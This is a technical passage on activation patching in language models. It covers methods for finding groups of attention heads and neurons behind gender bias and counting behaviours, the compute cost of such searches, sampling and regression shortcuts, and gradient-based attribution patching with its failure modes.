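In GPT-2 small, patching ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them. The first six heads chosen by greedy selection were all in layers 4 and 5, and patching whole layers also had the largest effects in the middle of the network. The share of heads needed was similar in other versions of GPT-2, at 6 to 8 per cent on WinoBias and 4 to 5 per cent on WinoGender, a smaller dataset of the same kind.

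Many of the other 134 heads lower the ratio, which cancels part of the increase from the heads that raise it. A small group of heads that raise the ratio can therefore match or exceed the net effect of all the heads.

Vig and colleagues also compared the joint effect of all the heads with the sum of their separate effects. Across the versions of GPT-2, the two differed by 0.7 to 11.3 per cent on WinoBias. They concluded that the heads mostly work independently and contribute different things. For instance, the three heads with the largest effects attended to different words in one example. Head 5.10 attended to the occupation that fits the stereotype, head 5.8 to the words after it, and head 4.6 to the other occupation.

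Neurons gave a very different result on prompts such as "The nurse said that". In GPT-2 small, the separate effects of all the neurons added up to 4.0, but their joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues took this as evidence that neurons strengthen each other's effects.

### Effects that multiply

Part of the difference between heads and neurons comes from measuring effects as proportional changes in a ratio. Suppose two patches each double the ratio of "he" to "she", so each has an effect of 1. If together they multiply the ratio by four, the joint effect is 3 and the interaction is 1. But the patches do not influence each other, since each doubles the ratio whether or not the other is present. On a logarithmic scale, their effects add exactly.

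Adding two small effects gives nearly the same result as multiplying them. Two heads that each raise the ratio by 5 per cent raise it by 10.25 per cent together if their effects multiply, an interaction of only 0.0025. But when many small effects multiply, their joint effect is about eˢ − 1, where s is their sum, and this grows quickly as s increases. The table applies this formula to the sums that Vig and colleagues measured for neurons.

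| Model | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect if they multiply | Measured joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled GPT-2 | 6.8 | 897 | 130.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.0 | 54 | 112.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.5 | 32 | 116.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.1 | 7 | 96.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.9 | 17 | 225.2 |

The calculation is rough because the measured effects are averages over 2,873 very different prompts. It suggests that multiplication alone could produce about half of the joint effect in GPT-2 small but a much smaller share in the larger models, where the neurons seem to strengthen each other. In the distilled model, the joint effect is smaller than multiplication would produce, so the neurons seem to overlap.

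### Searching with a continuous mask

Greedy selection was too slow for Vig and colleagues to use on neurons, because it tests every remaining component again at each step. Yan and colleagues replace this search with a calculation that adjusts all the components at once. Each component gets a mask value m between 0 and 1, which determines how much of its value comes from the source run:

patched value = (1 − m) × recomputed value + m × source value

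A mask value of 0 leaves the component alone, and 1 is an ordinary patch. Values in between give a blend that neither run produced, but they make the effect a smooth function of the mask, so the researchers can use gradients to see which way to move each value. The model's own weights stay fixed. The search minimises this quantity:

loss = 1 / (1 + effect) + λ₁ Σ mᵢ + λ₂ Σ mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)

The first term falls as the effect of the group rises. It is 1 when the patch has no effect, 0.5 when the effect is 1 and 0.01 when the effect is 99, so very large effects do not produce very large gradients. The λ₁ term penalises every component in the group, which keeps the group small. The λ₂ term is largest at m = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1.

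For one component, the slope of the two penalties together is λ₁ + λ₂(1 − 2m). If λ₁ is 0.001 and λ₂ is 0.002, the slope is positive below m = 0.75 and negative above it. The penalties then push any value below 0.75 towards 0 and any value above it towards 1. All mask values start at 0.5, so a component joins the group only if its effect is strong enough to carry it past that point. The search has four steps:

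1. Set every mask value to 0.5.
2. Run the model on a batch of sentences with the blended values and compute the loss.
3. Move each mask value a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, keeping it between 0 and 1.
4. After each pass through the data, count the components with a value above 0.5. Stop if the group is small enough, and otherwise continue with stronger penalties.

Yan and colleagues raise the penalties gradually because strong penalties at the start made the results worse. When they removed the λ₁ term in a test on GPT-2 small, the search no longer produced a small group, and without the λ₂ term it found groups with weaker effects. Davies and colleagues had optimised a similar mask in 2023, but their penalty left more values between 0 and 1. Rounding such values to 0 or 1 can change the patch a lot, so the group may lose much of the effect it had before rounding.

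Optimising a mask can find the pair that greedy selection missed. Suppose that partly patching C, D and E has an effect of m_C × m_D + 0.1 × m_E, where each m is the fraction of that component that is patched. If every m starts at 0.5, the gradient is 0.5 for m_C, 0.5 for m_D and 0.1 for m_E. The gradient for C is above zero because D is already half patched, and the search increases m_C and m_D faster than m_E.

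If A and A′ were exact duplicates, they would have the same gradient at every step, so their mask values would stay equal and the search would keep both or neither, though real heads are rarely so alike. The method also isn't guaranteed to find the best group, and reaching a chosen size takes some tuning of the penalties.

### Effects, overlap and speed

Yan and colleagues compared the mask with top-k selection, greedy selection and the best of 1,000 random groups. Like Vig and colleagues, they patched attention weights and measured proportional changes in the ratio of two continuations. The table gives the effects on WinoBias when each method could choose 20 per cent of a model's heads, with run times in minutes. The greedy selection time covers choosing up to 40 per cent of the heads, and the researchers left out runs that would have taken more than two days.

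| Model | Best random group | Top-k | Greedy | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.096 (10) | 0.111 (1.5) | 0.116 (68) | 0.115 (2.6) |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.247 (21) | 0.378 (8.2) | 0.406 (1,002) | 0.394 (5.3) |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.393 (65) | 0.531 (63) | | 0.563 (11) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.073 (75) | 0.090 (32) | | 0.094 (9.4) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.326 (51) | 0.358 (27) | | 1.007 (5.8) |

The mask's results were close to those of greedy selection wherever the researchers ran both, and the mask was much faster. On GPT-2 medium with WinoGender, the mask took 1.6 minutes, top-k selection took 2.8 and greedy selection took 357. On the smallest models, top-k selection was faster than the mask.

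The heads chosen with the mask also overlapped more with those from greedy selection than with those from top-k selection. Yan and colleagues divided the number of heads in both groups by the number in at least one, which gave 0.64 for the mask and greedy selection and 0.44 for the mask and top-k selection. If the groups are the same size, they share about 78 and 61 per cent of their heads, respectively. Two groups can therefore have almost the same effect even though about a fifth of their heads differ.

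With at most 15 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 small, the mask reached an effect of 8,655 on the occupation sentences, compared with 141 for top-k selection. Replacing the occupation in the prompt, which changes every neuron, had an effect of only 112 in the earlier study.

An effect of 8,655 is hard to interpret as a measure of the model's ordinary bias. The search selects neurons that push towards one pronoun and leaves out those that push towards the other, which puts the network in a state that neither prompt produces. The ratio can grow almost without limit as the probability of the other pronoun approaches zero. In GPT-2 medium, it reached about 68 million with at most 5 per cent of the neurons patched. Such a group shows how far patching can push the output, but not necessarily which neurons account for the change between the two prompts.

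The reported scores are also averages over the same sentences used in the search, 160 for WinoBias and 44 for WinoGender. With so few sentences, a search over many possible groups can select heads whose measured effect depends on peculiarities of those sentences. Testing the chosen heads on new sentences would show how much of their effect carries over.

### How independent are attention heads?

Yan and colleagues argue against studying components one at a time, because they found that pairs of heads in GPT-2 small interact. They patched pairs from layers 6, 8 and 9 on WinoBias and subtracted the sum of the separate effects from the joint effect. The joint effect was larger than the sum for some pairs and smaller for others. Vig and colleagues had concluded from the same model and dataset that heads mostly act independently.

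The two findings are compatible, because Vig and colleagues compared totals over all the heads, and positive and negative interactions can cancel in a total. Suppose three heads have an effect of 0.3 each. If one pair has an interaction of 0.2, another has −0.2 and the third has none, the joint effect is 0.9, the same as the sum of the separate effects. A small difference between the joint effect and the sum is therefore weak evidence about any particular pair.

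Comparing top-k with greedy selection gives a better idea of how much interactions between heads matter in practice. If heads did not interact, top-k selection would always find the best group. Yan and colleagues ran both methods on three versions of GPT-2, and greedy selection did better by between 1 and 17 per cent, depending on the model, dataset and group size. So interactions affect which heads belong in the best group, but in these models ranking heads by their separate effects still finds a group almost as good. Yan and colleagues describe strong non-linearity as a property of MLP neurons, "unlike attention heads".

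Llama-3.2-1B is an exception. On WinoBias, with a limit of 10 per cent of the heads, top-k selection scored 0.279, below both the best random group at 0.322 and the mask at 0.752. On WinoGender, top-k selection scored 0.450 at 10 per cent, above the mask's 0.366, but its effect fell to 0.366 when the group grew to 40 per cent of the heads, although every method is supposed to gain from a larger limit. The independence that Vig and colleagues reported for GPT-2 therefore may not hold for other models.

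The studies also used different sentences. Vig and colleagues removed those on which changing the pronoun had a negative or small effect, which left 87 for GPT-2 small, while Yan and colleagues used all 160. In the 2020 measurements, the total effect of the pronoun in GPT-2 small was 0.249 on the filtered sentences and 0.115 on all of them, so interactions of the same size would be about twice as large relative to the total when all the sentences are used.

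### Greedy curves for evidence effects

A search for the largest effect can overshoot the source run, as the neuron results show. Li and colleagues avoid this by scoring how closely a group reproduces a particular change. In their study of Pythia-410M, that change is the shift in the model's preferred answer when the numbers of Bs and Cs in the prompt are swapped. They patch the heads' outputs at the last position, not just their attention weights.

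Their score has two parts. For removal, they set the outputs of the group to zero and measure how much of the change disappears. For recovery, they replace the outputs with averages from prompts with the other counts, and average the results for the two directions:

recovery = 1 − |change to reproduce − change from the patch| / |change to reproduce|

If the change to reproduce is 2, a patch that produces a change of 2 scores 1, and a patch that produces 1 or 3 scores 0.5. A patch that produces 5 scores −0.5, which is worse than no patch.

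Testing all 384 heads at each step would take many runs, so the researchers first kept the 192 heads whose direct contribution to the answer changed most, then narrowed these to the 48 that scored best individually. Greedy selection chose up to 12 of these. The table gives removal and recovery as the group grew, for four ways of ordering the letters.

| Order of letters | 1 head | 3 heads | 8 heads | 12 heads |
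|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.91, 0.97 | 0.91, 0.98 | 0.92, 0.98 | 0.92, 0.98 |
| Cs first | 0.14, 0.17 | 0.37, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.69 | 0.66, 0.76 |
| Alternating | 0.47, 0.48 | 0.92, 0.91 | 0.93, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.93 |
| Random | 0.25, 0.28 | 0.61, 0.64 | 0.88, 0.84 | 0.89, 0.85 |

When the Bs come first, head 10.2 alone accounts for nearly the whole change, but when the Cs come first, the scores are still rising at 12 heads. The prompts contain the same numbers of letters, so the size of the group depends on how the evidence is arranged as well as how much there is.

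A group of heads selected for one letter order can score very differently on another. For alternating letters, greedy selection chose heads 17.3, 10.2 and 15.10, which together scored 0.91 for recovery. On prompts with the Bs first, head 10.2 alone scored 0.97, but adding the other two lowered the score to −0.47. The change to reproduce is also much smaller with the Bs first (0.24, compared with 1.66 for alternating letters), so an error of the same size is a larger fraction of it.

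The 12 heads chosen for prompts with the Cs first do not include head 10.2, yet their recovery score on prompts with the Bs first was 0.96. Two groups with no heads in common can therefore reproduce the same change almost equally well. Most of the 12 are in later layers than head 10.2 and may carry information that it supplied.

To measure how far greedy selection falls short of the best group, Li and colleagues tested all 256 possible combinations of heads in sets of eight. The largest shortfall was between 0.021 and 0.043, depending on the order of the letters, on a scale where a perfect group scores 1. The shortfall was this small even though the conditions for greedy selection's guarantee failed, since between 17 and 31 per cent of all possible additions lowered the score. But the test covers only small sets of heads, and the screening before greedy selection could have removed a pair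 like C and D, neither of which has an effect on its own.

Greedy selection also beat a top-k list of the same size, made up of the heads with the best individual patches. The greedy groups scored between 0.01 and 0.08 higher on the average of removal and recovery. However, the top-k list ranked heads only by recovery in one direction, while greedy selection used the full score, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of adding heads one at a time, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

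### Dividing a joint effect

After measuring a group's effect, a researcher may want to know how much each member contributed. Patching each member separately does not measure this if the members interact, and the gains in a greedy search depend on the order in which the search adds components. In the first example, whichever duplicate the search adds first has a gain of 0.6, and the other has a gain of 0.

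The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, removes the dependence on order by averaging over all possible orders. For each order, the researcher adds the components one at a time and records how much each one increases the effect. A component's Shapley value is its average increase, and the values of all the components add up to the effect of the whole group.

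| Component | Separate effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A′ | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If components interact only in pairs, a component's Shapley value is its separate effect plus half of each interaction that involves it. For A, this is 0.6 − 0.6/2 = 0.3, and for C it is 0 + 1.0/2 = 0.5. A, A′ and B form one group and C, D and E another, and the Shapley values in each group add up to 1.1. We used the same calculation for a group of two when we divided a head's change between its weights and its values by averaging over two orders.

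Three components have six possible orders, but a whole model has so many that researchers can only sample orders at random and average the results.

Choosing the two components with the highest Shapley values gives the best pair in both examples, but not always. If each duplicate had an effect of 1.2 instead of 0.6, A and A′ would have Shapley values of 0.6 each, still above B's 0.5. Choosing both would give an effect of 1.2, while A and B together would give 1.7. Shapley values also do not show how components are connected. Two heads in a chain, with an effect of 0.6 each and 0.6 together, get 0.3 each, the same as two duplicates with those effects.

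## What repeated patching costs and how grouping reduces it

Measuring each patch's effect takes a separate run of the model, so testing N components one at a time on P prompt pairs takes N × P patched runs. Gandikota and colleagues tested 1,152 heads on 200 pairs, which makes 230,400 patched runs. The unpatched runs add only 400 more, one source run and one baseline run per pair. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which applies patching to models that control robots, still lists the number of runs as the method's drawback.

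### How the number of runs grows

The number of patches depends mostly on how finely a researcher divides the model. Testing each head separately at every token multiplies that number by the length of the prompt, and testing connections between components multiplies it further. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) counts more than 79,000 connections in Gemma 2-2B and compares their importance across 64 kinds of addition problem. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla 70B, Google DeepMind's language model, treating each neuron as separate at each of 1,024 tokens.

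| What the researcher patches | Calculation | Patched runs |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of GPT-2 small, one pair | 12 × 12 | 144 |
| The same heads at each of 14 tokens, one pair | 144 × 14 | 2,016 |
| Heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, 200 pairs | 1,152 × 200 | 230,400 |
| Connections in Gemma 2-2B, one pair for each of 64 kinds of problem | 79,000 × 64 | 5.1 million |
| Neurons of Chinchilla 70B at each of 1,024 tokens, one pair | 2.6 million × 1,024 | 2.7 billion |

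At 1,000 runs a second, the last search would take about a month for a single prompt pair.

Greedy selection takes more tests than top-k selection. It tests N components in the first step, N − 1 in the second, and so on, so choosing k components takes kN − k(k−1)/2 tests. Choosing ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small therefore takes 1,395 tests, each on every prompt pair. With the 160 WinoBias sentences, greedy selection would need 223,200 runs and top-k selection would need 23,040.

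The formula predicts measured times well. It gives 47,124 tests for greedy selection of 40 per cent of the 384 heads in GPT-2 medium, or about 153, which is 123 times as many as top-k selection needs. When Yan and colleagues ran both methods on WinoBias, greedy selection took 122 times as long.

### Making each run cheaper

A researcher can also speed up patching without reducing the number of patches. The source run's values can be saved once and reused for every patch on that pair of prompts. A graphics processor can also run many patched copies of a prompt in one batch if they fit in memory, which takes less time but the same amount of arithmetic.

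A patched run can also start at the patched layer. Every value before that layer is the same as in the unpatched target run, so the code can save the residual stream from that run and continue from there. If the patches are evenly spread over the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, the average run covers 6.5 layers. The code can also skip the positions before the patched token, because the causal mask keeps a patch from affecting them. With patches evenly spread over 14 tokens, the average run covers 7.5 of them. Together, these reduce the work to (6.5 × 7.5) / (12 × 14), or 29 per cent, of full runs. The saving is much larger for patches at the last token, since only that position needs recomputing.

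Lower numerical precision can also reduce the compute each run needs, but patching often measures small differences that rounding can erase. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *PAHQ* with Automatic Circuit Discovery, a 2023 search method that tests one connection at a time and removes those with little effect. When they stored all of GPT-2's numbers in 8 bits instead of 32, the search could barely distinguish the connections of the known two-name circuit from the rest. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.98 at full precision.

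They then kept 32 bits only for the head under test, and used 8 bits for the other heads and 16 for everything else. The score recovered to 0.96, and the search took 20 minutes and 36 seconds instead of 99 minutes and 18 seconds. Most of the speedup depended on loading the full-precision numbers while other calculations were running; without this overlap, the search took 94 minutes. They acknowledge that faster runs do not solve the problem for the largest models, because the number of runs still grows with the model's size.

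### Patching blocks

If only a few components matter, a researcher can save runs by patching many at once. Block search divides the N components into blocks of size b and patches each block as a unit, which takes N/b runs. The researcher then patches the members of the blocks with large effects one by one. If m components matter and each is in a different block, this second stage takes mb runs:

cost = N/b + mb

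Larger blocks require fewer runs in the first stage and more in the second. The derivative of the total number of runs with respect to b is −N/b² + m, which is zero at b = √(N/m), so the minimum is 2√(Nm) runs. With 1,152 heads, four of which matter, the best block size is about 17. A size of 16 divides the heads evenly and requires almost the same number of runs.

| Block size | Runs for blocks | Runs for members | Total per pair |
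|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 288 | 16 | 304 |
| 16 | 72 | 64 | 136 |
| 64 | 18 | 256 | 274 |

Patching every head separately would take 1,152 runs per pair, more than eight times as many as with blocks of 16. The researcher doesn't know m in advance, but a wrong guess adds fairly few runs. If 16 heads matter instead of four, blocks of 16 take up to 328 runs, about a fifth more than the best block size would take.

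The method assumes that a block's effect is roughly the sum of its members' separate effects. Even when this holds, positive and negative effects can cancel within a block, as they can within a layer, and the search may then skip the block. Small effects can also obscure a large one. If the 15 other heads in a block each have an effect of 0.05 with a random sign, their sum is typically about 0.2 in size, so a head with an effect of 0.2 may not stand out.

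Interactions between components cause different errors. If two duplicate heads are in the same block, noising the block has a large effect, but noising its members one by one shows no effect. If they are in different blocks, the search never detects them.

Kramár and colleagues assign components to blocks at random, which makes cancellation between any two particular components unlikely. With 1,152 heads in blocks of 16, the chance that two given heads share a block is 15/1,151, or 1.3 per cent. If each layer were a block, opposing heads in the same layer, such as 10.0 and 10.7 in GPT-2 small, would always share one. Repeating the search with a new random assignment doubles the computation but would almost always separate a pair that had cancelled the first time.

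Their search opens the blocks from largest effect to smallest until it has used up its budget of runs. If the budget is large enough to open every block, cancellation delays the discovery of a component but doesn't prevent it.

### Splitting blocks in stages

A hierarchical search groups heads at several levels. Suppose one of 729 heads matters. The researcher patches three blocks of 243 heads, splits the one with the largest effect into three blocks of 81, and continues until single heads remain. This takes six levels with three patches each, or 18 runs, compared with 54 for an ordinary block search.

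Splitting N components into B parts at each level takes about B × log N / log B runs. Kramár and colleagues use B = 3 because it gives the lowest B / ln B of any whole number (2.73, compared with 2.89 for B = 2 or 4).

Grouping reduces computation by patching many heads at once, but cancellation and interactions are most likely to distort the result when the groups are very large. A misleading effect for a first-level block delays the discovery of all 243 heads in it. Starting with more, smaller blocks avoids the largest groups. Kramár and colleagues tried between two and 12 levels to find the arrangement that needed the least computation.

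### Random subsets

Subset sampling patches a new random selection of components in every run. Each component has the same probability p of being in the selection. To estimate the effect of component n, the researcher compares the runs that included it with those that did not:

estimate for n = mean effect of subsets with n − mean effect of subsets without n

Suppose heads X, Y and Z have separate effects of 0.6, 0.5 and 0, and these effects add.

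| Patched heads | Joint effect |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| X and Y | 1.1 |
| X and Z | 0.6 |
| Y and Z | 0.5 |

The mean effect is 0.85 for the two subsets with X and 0.25 for the two without it, so the estimate for X is 0.6. The same four results give estimates of 0.5 for Y and 0 for Z, although no run patched a head by itself. The example is too small to save any runs, but in a large model every run contributes to the estimates for all components.

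If components interact in pairs, the estimate is wrong by an amount that Kramár and colleagues derive:

expected estimate = separate effect of n + p × (sum of n's interactions with all other components)

If patching either of two duplicate heads has an effect of 0.6, and patching both also has an effect of 0.6, their interaction is −0.6. With p = 0.5, the expected estimate for each head is 0.3, the same as its Shapley value. With p = 0.01, the expected estimate is 0.594, close to the effect of patching the head alone. But many small interactions can add up. If a neuron has an interaction of 0.001 with each of 10,000 others, the error is 0.1 even at p = 0.01.

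A small p reduces this error but requires more runs, because each run patches fewer components. At p = 0.01, patching each component about 100 times takes 10,000 runs. Kramár and colleagues chose between 0.01 and 0.03 after finding that larger values performed worse.

For one prompt pair, patching each of 1,152 heads separately takes 1,152 runs, far fewer than the 10,000 that subset sampling would use. Subset sampling becomes useful with many prompts, because each run can draw a new prompt pair along with a new subset, while block and hierarchical searches have to repeat their runs for every pair. It can then estimate average effects over 200 pairs in 10,000 runs, whereas patching every head separately on every pair would take 230,400. However, the estimate is a signed average, so opposite effects on different prompts cancel.

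### Regression on random subsets

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Madry, 2024) also disables random subsets of components, but fits a linear regression to the results. The regression assigns each component a number so that the numbers for a disabled subset add up as closely as possible to the change in the output. Unlike the difference between two means, the regression accounts for which other components were disabled at the same time.

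If only a few components matter, a regression can find them with fewer tests than there are components. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, used this to find the attention heads that language models need for tasks such as solving maths problems. They set the outputs of random groups of heads to zero, measured the model's accuracy, and fitted a regression with one coefficient per head and a penalty on coefficient size that pushes most coefficients to zero. In theory, finding k important heads among N this way takes a number of tests roughly proportional to k log(N/k), instead of N. In the version that worked best, every head was in about the same number of groups.

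The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when each method's five chosen heads were removed from Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. The number of tests is in brackets, and each maths or programming test used 100 problems.

| Task | Greedy | Top-k | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 55.4 (5,120) | 47.9 (1,024) | 48.4 (100) |
| Programming | 20.0 (5,120) | 17.0 (1,024) | 16.0 (200) |
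| Swearing | 87.5 (5,120) | 59.9 (1,024) | 85.4 (200) |
| Rhyming | 59.3 (5,120) | 43.4 (1,024) | 34.5 (100) |

The regression used a tenth to a fifth as many tests as top-k selection and did about as well on maths and programming, better on swearing and worse on rhyming. Its results vary. The average fall was 40.6 points over three repetitions on maths with 100 tests.

The regression is less reliable for identifying individual heads. Of the five heads with the largest effects on maths when measured separately, it found on average a third with 100 tests and about half with 300. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads, 16.21 and 15.13, account for most of the loss, and the others matter too little for the methods to agree on them. An earlier study of arithmetic found that these two heads attend to the first and second numbers in a sum.

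Setting heads to zero also finds some that matter for almost any prompt. Head 1.29, for example, was important for maths, programming and general questions. The researchers had to filter such heads out afterwards.

The regression treats interactions as noise. *ProxySPEX* (2025) includes them by fitting decision trees to the results of random subsets and extracting the important interactions from the trees. There are 523,776 pairs among 1,024 heads, so the method relies on a pattern in which, when several components interact, smaller groups of them usually interact too. When Bair and colleagues tried it with 500 tests on 96 heads in three layers, removing the five heads it chose lowered maths accuracy by 41.9 points. Their own method produced a drop of 41.1 points with 300 tests on all 1,024 heads. Finding a group of heads whose removal greatly lowers accuracy therefore did not require a model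 of interactions here, but studying how heads work together still would.

### Finding and checking the largest effects

Block effects and subset estimates only suggest which components may be important. A researcher can verify them by patching the most promising components one at a time and measuring their exact effects. Testing a component that turns out to be unimportant adds one run per prompt pair. An important component with a low estimate is a bigger problem, because the researcher may stop before testing it.

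Kramár and colleagues therefore compared search methods by the total number of runs needed to find and verify the K components with the largest effects. Suppose a method takes 100 runs to produce its estimates, ranks nine of the ten most important components in its first nine places, and puts the tenth in place 400. Finding nine of them takes 109 runs, but finding all ten takes 500. With a perfect ranking known in advance, it would take only ten. They also reported the number of runs needed to find 90 per cent of the important components, so that one badly ranked component would not dominate the comparison.

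The experiments used four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One prompt pair was about which country Barcelona or Beijing is in, another came from the two-name task, and a third was unrelated text. The experiments also used sets of 120 two-name pairs and 100 pairs that differed in whether "a" or "an" came next. For each pair, the search covered either the neurons or the attention heads' queries, keys, values and outputs, separately at every token.

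Block search, hierarchical search and subset sampling all improved on patching components in random order, and attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients, did better than all three. But Kramár and colleagues are less sure that gradients work well for whole layers or groups of layers, where a patch makes a larger change. If there are too many layers or groups to patch separately, they recommend block search for a single prompt pair and subset sampling for many. They tested only a few sets of prompts, because knowing which effects are largest requires patching every component, which the methods are meant to avoid.

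Recent studies also reduce computation by excluding most components before patching. *APP* (2025) first removes heads that seem unimportant for the task, 56 per cent of them on average, and then runs ordinary path patching on the rest. It reports a speed-up of 60 to 93 per cent. The speed-up can exceed the reduction in heads if the search tests pairs of heads, because removing 56 per cent of the heads removes about 81 per cent of the pairs.

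*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranks heads with a test that takes less compute than patching, then patches only the top 50. Its separate greedy search stops after ten heads, or earlier if the next head adds less than 5 per cent of the first head's effect. This stopping rule saves runs but may miss heads that only work together.

Screening reduced Li and colleagues' greedy search of Pythia-410M from 4,542 tests to 702. Of these, 192 were for single heads and 510 were for choosing 12 heads from the best 48.

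### How large an effect the search could have missed

After verifying the most promising components, a researcher can use random subsets of the others to put a limit on the effects that remain. Kramár and colleagues set aside the 1,024 components with the largest gradient-based estimates and sampled subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they calculated the difference between the mean effects of subsets with and without it. The uncertainty of this difference is:

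standard error = √(s₊² / n₊ + s₋² / n₋)

Here n₊ is the number of subsets that include the component, and s₊ is the standard deviation of their effects. n₋ and s₋ are the same quantities for subsets without it. The researchers then used a statistical test to find the smallest threshold they could be confident the component's true effect did not exceed. With many samples, the threshold for 99 per cent confidence is approximately the size of the estimate plus 2.33 standard errors.

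| Component (invented numbers) | Estimate | Standard error | 99% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.043 |
| Second | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.057 |

If these were the only remaining components, the limit for the whole search would be 0.057, the larger of their two limits. It comes from the component with the smaller estimate, because that estimate is less certain. Four times as many samples would halve the standard errors and, if the estimates stayed the same, lower the overall limit to about 0.033.

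In one test on a single prompt pair, this method found the largest missed effect fairly early. On a set of many pairs with no large missed effect, the limit kept falling as the number of samples grew. Checking many pairs also took much less computation than verifying the top 1,024 components on every pair, because each sample needed only one pair.

The limit holds only if the measured effects vary roughly normally and interactions are small, since interactions bias the estimates. It also applies only to individual effects, so it cannot rule out a large joint effect.

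## Estimating patch effects from gradients

Attribution patching uses three passes through the model to estimate the effect of every possible patch for a pair of prompts. The estimates come from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an internal value changes slightly. A patch usually makes a larger change, so an estimate is accurate only if the output keeps changing at about the same rate from the old value to the new one.

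### A straight-line estimate

Let a be a component's value in the target run and a′ its value in the source run. Let M(a) be the output measure, such as the logit difference, when the component has the value a and all later components recompute. The patch effect is M(a′) − M(a). A first-order Taylor expansion approximates M near a by a straight line, which gives:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

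Here ∇M(a) is the gradient, which lists the rate at which M changes as each entry of a increases. For example, if a patch changes a head's output from (1.0, 2.0) to (1.5, 1.0) and the gradient is (0.8, −0.6), the estimated effect is 0.5 × 0.8 + (−1.0) × (−0.6) = 1.0.

The source run provides a′ for every component, and the target run provides a. One backward pass then provides all the gradients, because it uses the chain rule to work back from the output measure to the first layer, computing the gradients for each layer in turn. Each estimate then takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum.

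Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced the method and estimated how much computation it saves. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the three passes together take about as much as four forward passes. Patching each of the 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL separately at each of 100 tokens would take 120,000 forward passes, or 30,000 times as much computation.

The gradient has to come from the run that receives the patch, which is the clean run in noising and the corrupted run in denoising. This rules out combining noising with KL divergence from the clean run as the measure. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that this divergence is zero, its minimum, in the clean run itself. Every gradient is zero at a minimum, so the estimate would be zero for every component. In denoising, the divergence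 starts above zero, so the problem does not arise.

Straight-line estimates are also additive, so the estimate for an attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads, whatever the actual effect of patching them together. If heads C and D have an effect only in combination, a small change in either one alone does nothing, so both gradients and both scores are zero.

The same formula works for attention weights and gives a separate score for each head and each pair of positions. Nanda considers it well suited to them because changing a weight scales a value vector, which is a linear operation. A simpler variant needs no second prompt. It multiplies each attention weight by its gradient to estimate how much the output would change if that weight were set to zero. A large weight with no influence on the answer gets a low score, whereas an ordinary attention map shows only that the weight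 is large. Without a second prompt, however, the scores also reflect everything that matched prompts would hold constant, such as the fact that a name comes next.

### Saturated attention

The straight line can fail badly for queries and keys. If a head reads only two positions, with scores s₁ and s₂, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid function of the gap between them:

A₁ = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

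The slope of this function is A₁(1 − A₁). When the gap is 6, the head gives the first position a weight of 0.998, and the slope is only 0.0025. The attention is saturated, so small changes in the scores barely affect it. Now suppose a patch on the query changes the gap to −1.

| | Gap of 6 to −1 | Gap of −1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual change in weight | −0.729 | +0.729 |
| Change estimated from the gradient | −0.017 | +1.376 |

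When the patch starts from a gap of 6, the gradient estimate is about 42 times too small. When the patch is reversed, the estimate is greater than 1, the largest possible change in an attention weight. The underestimate is the more serious error because the component may then rank too low for anyone to check it with a real patch.

Kramár and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the softmax exactly and using gradients only for the steps after it. For a query, they combine the source run's query with the target run's keys, which gives the weights A′ that the patch would really produce. The estimate is then:

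estimated effect = Σⱼ (A′ⱼ − Aⱼ) × ∂M/∂Aⱼ

If the gradient is 2 for the first position's weight and 0 for the second's, the corrected estimate in the example is −1.46, compared with −0.03 from ordinary attribution patching.

Keys take more work because patching one key can change many rows of attention weights. Recomputing all those rows for every key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. A much faster calculation is possible because changing one key alters only one score in each row, and the softmax then rescales the row's other weights by a common factor. Kramár and colleagues' version takes no more computation than the attention in an ordinary run, and the whole correction for queries and keys takes less than two extra forward passes.

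In a test on Pythia-12B with the prompt about which country Barcelona is in, many of the components that ordinary attribution patching had ranked much too low were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights a lot. The correction moved most of them up, but it covers only the softmax of the patched head. For example, patching the output of an S-inhibition head changes the queries of later name mover heads, and the estimate still uses a linear approximation of the softmax in those heads.

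### Effects that nearly cancel

An estimate can also be wrong when a component's direct and indirect effects almost cancel. For example, a patch might raise the logit difference by 2.0 directly and lower it by 1.8 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimate is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true effect.

Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk with a method called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero, which removes every route through that layer. It then averages the sizes of the resulting estimates, ignoring their signs. In a model with 24 layers, the component above would get these estimates:

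| Layer removed from the backward pass | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The later layer that carries the indirect effect | 2.0 |
| The component's own layer | 0 |
| Any of the other 22 layers | 0.02 |

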